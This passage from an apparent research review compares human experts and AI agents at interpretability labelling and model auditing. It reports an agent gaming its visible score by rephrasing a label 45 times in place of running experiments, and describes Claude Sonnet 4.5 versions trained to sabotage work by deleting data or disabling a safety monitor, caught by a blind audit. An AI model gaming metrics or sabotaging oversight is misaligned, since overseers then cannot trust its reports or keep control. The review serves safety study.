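The agent's accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent relied on memory or because the real pattern was still detectable despite the noise.

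Scoring agents by their agreement with a published expert account can rank a less accurate agent above a more accurate one, and it can never show that an agent is better than the experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the published account is right about 80 of 100 components. An agent that investigates independently is right about 90, including 72 of those 80. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the experts, it agrees with the published account on 72 components and scores 72%. A second agent that recites the published account from memory scores 100%, although it is right about only 80.

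The researchers also tried a measure that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the size of the change gives a distance between them. For each head, let *p* be its average distance to the others in its group and *q* its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is

(*q* − *p*)/max(*p*, *q*),

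which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative for heads in the wrong group. On the five circuits the researchers scored this way, the experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07. The experts did better than the agent's average on all five, although the agent's best run beat them on three.

So experts kept an advantage even when their own answers were not the standard. But the measure shows only whether components belong together, not whether anyone has described their function correctly, and it applies only to attention heads. For debugging, a planted defect or a measured experiment is a better standard than a published explanation, because neither depends on what an expert noticed or an agent remembered.

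### Experts lose to a labelling program

Replacing expert agreement with an automatic score can create the opposite problem. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of labelling 27 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote labels after testing their own prompts and changing the features' strengths. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote labels with similar tools. Delphi, a standard labelling program, had the same model write each label in one step from a set of examples. Each label was then scored with the usual prediction tests.

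| Source of the label | Predicting active passages | Predicting active tokens | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

The score clearly favoured automation, but Parkhamchuk and Payne think it penalised the experts for being careful. For one feature, Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on passages. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert described how it affected the next word, which this kind of score does not reward.

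The researchers' preference for the experts' labels is partly their own judgement, and a label that nobody can use to predict a feature may be of little use to a debugger either. But they had already found faults by hand in 19 of 50 Delphi labels, despite Delphi's high average score. Seven left out part of what activated the feature, seven left out its effect on the output, two were wrong and three were unclear.

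The agent could see its score and learned to pursue a higher one. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times, gaining about two percentage points, and did not investigate further. It rarely used the tool for changing a feature's strength because the results did not raise its score. An agent scored this way that took over an expert's work would skip the experiments that matter most for finding a cause.

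A feature's effect on a model's output is often not what the inputs that activate it suggest. *From Input to Output* describes an agent that labels both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the text the model writes. The two labels had different meanings for 70.7% of the features where the agent could describe both reliably. Its input labels scored 13.1 percentage points higher than an earlier agent's, and its output labels scored 38.9 points higher than those of another automatic method. Both comparisons were with other software, not with human experts.

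### Experts and agents working together

No published experiment appears to compare experts alone, agents alone and the two together at debugging the same models with extracted concepts. The closest is a blind audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team had trained three of the versions to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, but not to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

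The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The researcher, working from the agent's material, identified all five models correctly. The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them, because even the harmless models often misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

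This supports having software search and a person judge what is important. The evidence is limited because one person audited five models, and coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. No one audited the models without the agent, though reading hundreds of conversations in two hours would have been hard. The agent would also have found all three sabotaging models by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. A person might therefore contribute less if the summarising method improved.

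Working with an agent can also make people less critical. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. Agents suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of approaches. But they often accepted the agents' judgements and drafts with little change, and some suggestions narrowed what they tried next.

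Park and colleagues did not include a group of agents working alone, so the study cannot show how much the people contributed to the higher rate. The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such findings. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a failure after a repair. They also thought the agents themselves needed testing.

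Agents have also begun to take over the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents worked to improve scores on public benchmarks, so they could only address failures that people had already identified and built a way to measure.
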